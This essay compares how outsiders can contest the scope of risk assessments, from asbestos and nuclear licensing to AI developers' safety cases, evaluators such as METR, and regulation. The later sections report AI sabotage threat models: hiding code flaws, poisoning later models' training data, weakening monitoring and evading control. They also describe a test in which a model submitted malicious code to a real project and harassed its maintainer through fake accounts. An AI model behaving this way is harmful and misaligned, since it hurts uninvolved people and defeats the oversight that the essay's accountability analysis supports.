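In the railway case, the agency had wide discretion over the scope of its review. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had less when it assessed asbestos, because Congress had defined what an assessment of a chemical must cover. The Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, requires the EPA to evaluate a chemical's "conditions of use", meaning the circumstances in which it is intended, known or reasonably expected to be made, processed, distributed, used or disposed of.

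In 2017 the EPA decided to exclude "legacy" uses from its risk assessments, meaning uses for which a product was no longer sold. Its asbestos assessment would therefore have covered only the few products still on sale. It would have left out the old insulation still in the walls and ceilings of many American buildings, although an electrician who drilled through it could breathe in the fibres.

Health and environmental groups and a trade union challenged the rule behind this decision. In *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. EPA* (2019), a federal appeals court in California ruled mostly for them on this point. The judges reasoned that insulation in a wall is still in use, whether or not anyone still makes it, so the EPA had to consider that use and the insulation's disposal after removal. The court let the EPA leave out asbestos that people had already thrown away, because nobody was still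 using it or disposing of it.

The EPA split its work into two parts. In 2020 it finished the first, on asbestos products still in commerce, and in 2024 it banned those uses. Another lawsuit, by a group representing asbestos victims, led to a deadline for the second part, on older uses. In November 2024, the EPA concluded that these also posed an unreasonable risk, mainly to people who disturb the material during construction, demolition or firefighting.

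The objectors had to show that the statute's words covered old insulation, not that it was dangerous, which the EPA had never denied. This is an advantage of having a legislature define the scope, but the correction was slow. The assessment came five years after the ruling, and removing any asbestos would require further action.

### Objections to nuclear licences

Objectors to a nuclear licence in the United States can request a hearing that is more like a trial. When a company applies for a licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announces the application and usually allows 60 days for requests. A panel of the commission's judges then decides whether to grant a hearing.

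People who ask for a hearing must show that the licence could affect them. For a power reactor, living within 50 miles is normally enough. They must also submit at least one "contention", a specific objection. For it to be admitted, they must state the issue, explain its basis, support it with facts or expert opinion, and show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding, matters to a finding the commission has to make, and raises a genuine dispute with the application. The commission tightened these rules in 1989 because it thought its panels had been hearing objections based on little more than speculation.

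The condition about scope makes it hard to contest the scope at a hearing. Suppose a reactor's operator has applied to run it for another 20 years, and a resident says that the town has grown and its roads could no longer handle an evacuation. The commission's rules exclude emergency planning from licence renewal, on the ground that it supervises such plans continuously. The panel would reject her objection without considering the roads. She could ask for a waiver of the rule or petition the commission to change it, but both are harder than objecting.

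Objectors have sometimes got further in the courts. The group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider a terrorist attack on a planned spent fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The commission refused, calling the environmental effects of terrorism too speculative to study under the National Environmental Policy Act. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the commission could not exclude the subject on those grounds. The commission then studied an attack and concluded that the effects would not be significant. It kept its old position in other parts of the country, and another appeals court accepted that position in 2009. The scope of a nuclear assessment therefore depended partly on which court had authority over the site.

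In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and to streamline its hearings. This section describes the rules in force at the time of the order.

### Five points of comparison

An outsider who wants to contest the scope of a risk assessment needs to know about it in time, see the documents, have the right to object, get an answer, and have a way to get the scope changed.

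| | Environmental assessment in England | Environmental review in the US | US chemicals law | US nuclear licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Usually after the scope is settled | At the start of a full review | When the EPA publishes the scope or a draft evaluation | When the commission announces an application |
| **Access to documents** | The developer's statement and the information gathered | The agency's review | The evaluation, except for trade secrets | The application, except for trade secrets and security details |
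| **Standing** | Anyone with a sufficient interest, including environmental groups | People the project would harm, and groups they belong to | People the chemical could harm, and groups they belong to | People the licence could affect, if they also have an admissible contention |
| **Duty to answer** | The council must consider comments and publish its main reasons | The agency must be able to defend its choice in court; rules on comments vary | The EPA must consider comments and give reasons | The panel must rule on each contention and hear those it admits |
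| **Power to change the scope** | Strong: a court can overturn the permission | Weak since 2025: courts defer, and the approval may stand | Strong where the statute defines the scope | Weak inside the hearing, because the commission's rules set the scope |

Of the four, nuclear licensing has perhaps the strongest duty to answer objections but one of the weakest powers to change the scope. Environmental assessment in England is nearly the reverse, with a weaker duty to answer and a stronger power to change the scope. A council can deal with an objection in a few lines, as Surrey did when its officers' report noted residents' concerns about the climate. Lord Leggatt held that noting those concerns was no substitute for an assessment that the public could debate.

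The rights also depend on one another. In 2025, a Northern Irish judge overturned the approval of the new A5 road, partly because officials had produced new emissions estimates without letting the public comment on them. Residents had standing and could object, but they could not challenge estimates they had not seen.

Outsiders have the most power to change the scope of an assessment when somebody other than the assessor has defined it. In Surrey and in the asbestos case, judges compared the scope with the words of a law. Where the standard is the assessor's own judgment, as it largely is for American agencies since Seven County, even the best-informed objector may achieve little. As Ulrich argued, an objector does not always need expertise. Finch's case rested on a question anyone could ask, and answering it took one multiplication.

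### The case for discussing scope early

All four procedures let outsiders object to a scope that someone else has set. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, argued that outsiders should help set it. At the time, officials tended to involve the public mainly by explaining the results to them. The committee thought this was too late, because analysts had already chosen which harms to study, for whom, and how to measure them.

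Such choices can reverse a conclusion. The risk researchers Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch pointed out that between 1950 and 1970 American coal mines became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. A mining company could call the first measure the obvious one and a miners' union could say the same of the second, and neither could settle the matter by collecting more data.

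The committee recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. Officials, scientists and the people concerned would first discuss what the problem was. Scientists would then study the questions that emerged, and the whole group would discuss the findings and might raise new questions. The committee reasoned that people in a democracy are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, know things that analysts do not, and are more likely to accept a decision they helped to shape.

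The last of these is the least certain, since people who took part and lost may be angrier than people who never heard of the decision. The second is easier to check. If residents had helped set the scope in Surrey, someone would very probably have asked about burning the oil, as the council's own officers did. But the developer could still have ignored them, so early discussion needs a rule that stops developers from ignoring the result.

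The committee advised agencies to judge at the outset how much discussion each decision needed, because it did not want a long public process for every one. In making that judgment, the agency is also deciding a question of scope.

### Delay, expense and well-funded objectors

Dobkin (2025) describes how litigation has made NEPA reviews wider, slower and more expensive, and asks whether a law about disclosure has become a tool for blocking projects. An agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to write 3,600 pages, most of which few members of the public will read. In *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, Driggs, Thomas and Granier cite the Kensington gold mine in Alaska, which they say started production 17 years late because of NEPA delays and litigation. Two of them represented a mining association in the Seven County case, and their example is extreme. The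 mine's best-known lawsuit, which reached the Supreme Court in 2009, was about water pollution permits under a different law.

Delay can also harm people outside the boundary. The kind of review that delays an oil railway may also delay a power line from a wind farm, and the people who would have breathed cleaner air are unlikely to be represented in court.

Going to court costs money, so the objectors who get that far may not be those with most at stake. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permits, studied appeals in NEPA cases between 2013 and 2022. It found that advocacy groups brought nearly three quarters of the appeals, that ten organisations accounted for about a third of the groups' cases, and that agencies won about 80 per cent of all the appeals. A national group may represent residents well, but it chooses which ones. In England, an individual who loses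 an environmental case normally has to pay the other side no more than £5,000, which reduces the problem, but Finch's case still took almost five years and went through three courts.

Companies can use such procedures too, and they may also be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty, which villagers who lose a planning case cannot do. West Cumbria Mining, which wanted to open a coal mine at Whitehaven, intervened in the Finch case to support the Court of Appeal's approach. After the mine lost its planning permission, the company and its Singaporean majority owner brought a treaty claim against the UK in August 2025. Tromans and colleagues call it the first claim the UK has faced under the international convention for investment disputes.

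Some of the delay comes from leaving effects out of the assessment. In 2019, Horse Hill's developer could have included the emissions from burning its oil at almost no cost, and the council could still have approved the wells. Instead, as Solicitors Journal's *Making sense of the decision in Finch* explains, the ruling meant the permission would be quashed and the application would go back to the council.

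## Who should contest the scope of an AI developer's safety case?

Few laws set out what an AI developer's safety case must cover, so people who dispute its scope can rarely go to court as Sarah Finch did. They usually need some other standing, such as an invitation from the developer, a government post or a job inside the company.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic's risk reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases, since in each, the company uses evidence to argue that certain risks are low. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of them, first in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

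For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had already chosen the scope. It considered eight ways Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, such as hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models or distorting decisions in major governments. Anthropic did not try to cover other harms from AI.

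METR accepted the list of eight but disputed the conclusion's scope. Anthropic wanted to apply the conclusion to other models in the near future, provided certain conditions held. METR also wanted it to depend on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, a condition Anthropic had included in 2025. Another company's safeguards might be weaker, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage there.

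METR made two more objections about scope in May, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, but its evidence concerned only AI research, which it treated as an early indicator for the rest. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR's second objection was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. It argued that a model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress enormously.

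The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The most reassuring answer they could choose was that the model had less than a 50 per cent chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including months of public use without any credible report of such automation.

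Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response to METR's first draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) complained in the original version of its May review that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative. It dropped the complaint from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the mistake.

However, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. It could also have vetoed a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing from it. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could edit the text.

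The terms changed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as such.

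Three weeks later, METR published two documents that show this arrangement's strengths and limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator whose findings could be vetoed might have hesitated to publish that. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so readers have to take most of the reasons for METR's conclusion on trust.

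Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why trust is a poor substitute for public evidence. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop such methods.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the social ties between the two organisations would disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to people at AI companies. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies give it access to their models. The November review shows that these ties don't stop METR from disagreeing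 with Anthropic in public. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

Evaluators also draw boundaries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined how close the agents were to seizing control directly, but left out "all forms of indirect undermining of human control" (quoted in *AI Safety Assessment*, 2026). Although METR declared this omission, somebody else still needs to contest its scope when it replaces the developer as author.

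### A government institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff answer to ministers and, through them, to Parliament. The government set it up in 2023 without legal power to demand access to a model or to block its release.

Ministers can also narrow what the UK's AI Security Institute studies. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, but someone who is turned down for a job by a biased hiring program can no longer expect much help from the institute.

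In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that no harm had resulted. It then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. Anthropic publicly called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

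A developer should want this evidence in its safety case, and the institute published it although it was embarrassing for both parties. But the maintainer was affected by the test without being involved in it. The institute had misjudged what could cross a boundary, the same kind of mistake OpenAI made with Hugging Face.

### Regulators and legislators

The European Union has gone furthest in telling developers which harms to consider. Its AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how. It names four risks that every company following its safety chapter must assess:

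- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The company must also look for others, starting with a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to mental health, democratic processes, the environment and non-human welfare. To draw up the list, the company has to consider what it knows about the model and similar ones, including past incidents, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses each risk, for example by asking how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and decides which ones are systemic.

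The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it have been binding since 2 August 2025. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that it complies. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

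A list of harms drawn up by outsiders can return a harm to a safety case's scope after the developer has removed it, as happened in part with persuasion at OpenAI. The open-ended part of the Code is weaker, because the company decides whether a further risk is systemic. A firm such as RobotCorp, which builds on someone else's model, has a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. People whom the model harms can complain to the national authorities that oversee AI products, but those authorities do not supervise the models.

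California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The law fixes the definition as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades its developer's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A developer can therefore comply without considering the scams that people commit with a model's help, however many there are. Members of the public can report a safety incident to the state's emergency office, but only the attorney general can seek a fine.

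Developers also try to influence which legislature decides. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress leaked in 2026, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises it for overriding a good deal of state law. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered a similar critic by pointing out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version. Both the criticism and the reply can be true. A single federal rule might be better than fifty state ones, but it would leave objectors with fewer places to object.

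### Staff

Employees see evidence long before any regulator does and know what earlier drafts of a safety case contained, but they also have the most to lose. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

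The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing what the investigation found. A company needs to protect its secrets, some of which could help an attacker. But evaluators depend on employees to tell them what a report leaves out, and employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less.

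SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing safety staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover outside evaluators such as METR. It also does not cover dangers that fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who thinks the definition is too narrow may have to argue the point without this protection.

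Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body, can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### Voters and attorneys general

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

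These voters didn't need access to a developer's files because they could read their own bills. But they were contesting where companies may build, not what a safety case should cover. A developer that loses such a vote can build in another county without changing its risk assessment.

Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Users' chats were among the assets for sale, and state attorneys general objected, as TechSpot reports in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the buyer would receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The announcement does not show whether the objection led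 to that exception.

The attorneys general were acting as witnesses in Ulrich's sense, arguing for people who mostly had no lawyer in the proceedings. They contested the sale of private conversations under bankruptcy law, and they too did not address safety cases. Both episodes suggest that people use whatever procedure is open to them, and no comparable procedure exists for contesting the scope of a safety case.

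| | What they can see | Whom they depend on | Whom they speak for | Who has to answer them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** | Internal evidence, much of which it may not publish | Donors, and developers for access | The public interest, as METR sees it | Nobody, by law |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Its own tests and what developers share | Ministers, and developers for access | The British government | Nobody, by law |
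| **EU AI Office** | Reports that developers must supply, and more on request | The European Commission | The EU public, indirectly | The developer, which risks a fine |
| **Staff** | Most of the evidence in their own area | The developer | Themselves, and anyone they choose to defend | Nobody, though California bans some reprisals |
| **Voters and attorneys general** | Mostly public facts | The electorate | Residents or consumers | Local authorities, or a court |

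Most of those who see the evidence for a safety case depend on the developer, and independent parties see little of it. The AI Office is formally an exception, but its enforcement powers are only four months old.

### What happens when people take part

A developer could also invite affected people to help set the scope. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) finds that people whom AI systems affect have little or no say in how companies and governments develop them. Few AI developers would accept a rule as strong as one the paper cites from India, where the law generally requires the consent of 80 per cent of affected families when the government acquires land for a private company's project.

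There are practical reasons to ask lay people about scope. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, cite research suggesting that experts may consider too narrow a range of harms, while lay people notice everyday consequences that experts miss. They gave participants short stories about a biased AI system in medical diagnosis or hiring and asked which harms might follow for a particular person. The answers varied with the setting and the person's role. They show which harms people find plausible, not which ones will happen, but someone drawing up a scope first needs a list of plausible harms.

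*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) shows that taking part often changes little. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, whose links to AI systems were mostly indirect. They conclude that participation is meaningful only if people know enough to decide, can refuse, and can influence the result, in that order. Many people do not meet the first condition, because nobody has told them that their writing helped to train a model. Ajmani and colleagues also describe "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show. They cite a review of participatory AI projects in which researchers had tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of learning from them.

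Ajmani and colleagues mention one attempt that succeeded, a project on software that predicts risks to children, in which including parents gave a fuller picture of the software's likely faults. But child welfare is a bounded problem, and researchers can find the parents involved. None of these studies asked lay people to set the scope of a frontier model's safety case, so they don't show how well that would work.

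### Experts, elected bodies or the people affected

The argument for leaving scope to experts is that the most serious risks are technical. Someone who has never heard of a model weakening its own monitoring software cannot ask for a safety case to cover it. A scope that followed public concern would probably cover current scandals but miss the risk of a future disaster. Developers also release models every few months, which leaves little time for hearings. But because the methods are unsettled, as Cotra points out, even the experts are relying partly on judgment.

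Supporters of elected bodies can start from Ulrich's point that nobody is an expert on what ought to count. Whether 50 deaths are worse than a rigged election is a value judgment. DeepMind left such questions to society, and societies usually settle them through legislatures. Legislatures can bind unwilling companies, and voters can replace their members. But they move slowly and answer only to their own voters, even though California's definition of catastrophe influences safety documents for models that people use in Nairobi and Manila.

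People who bear a harm need a right to object and get a reasoned answer, though not a right to decide. A majority can overlook them as easily as a company can, as when a village of wool producers outvotes three households that share a spring. They may also be the first to know that something is wrong. Hearing everyone would be difficult because a popular model has hundreds of millions of users and affects many people who never use it, and a rival company could file objections too. Nuclear regulators deal with this by hearing only specific, supported objections. An AI regulator could do the same, as long as its rules allowed challenges to scope.

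Each of these claims is strongest on a different part of the decision, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a pensioners' group finds that 30,000 people have lost an average of $50,000 each to scam calls that a model helped to write. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single incident comes near $1 billion, so the developer's safety case leaves fraud out. The group objects, and the developer has to reply. Experts then estimate how many of the scams would have happened without the model. If a third would have, the model accounts for $1 billion of the losses. The pensioners could not have made this estimate, but without their objection perhaps nobody would have asked for it. A legislature has to decide whether many small losses should count together.

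Under this division, the developer would still write the safety case and could propose its scope, but it would no longer have the final say on what the case leaves out.

### A witness for people not yet born

Loss of control over AI could harm future people more than anyone, but they cannot object, vote, leak a document or disown a witness who represents them badly. Their witness would therefore need safeguards that do not depend on them: a public mandate, funding and tenure that no developer controls, access to the unredacted evidence, and a right to a reply. The witness would also have to publish their reasoning so that others could dispute it.

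Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Public bodies there must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and explain any refusal to follow them. No AI developer has a comparable duty. METR has some of the access a similar commissioner would need, but it has no public mandate. Attorneys general do have one, but it is to represent people who are alive now.

Even a well-placed witness would have to guess what future people would want. One witness might ask a developer to delay a model because a catastrophe could leave no future generations. Another might oppose the delay because the model could help cure diseases that those generations would otherwise inherit. A regulator that appointed only one of them would already have made a boundary judgment about which future to protect.
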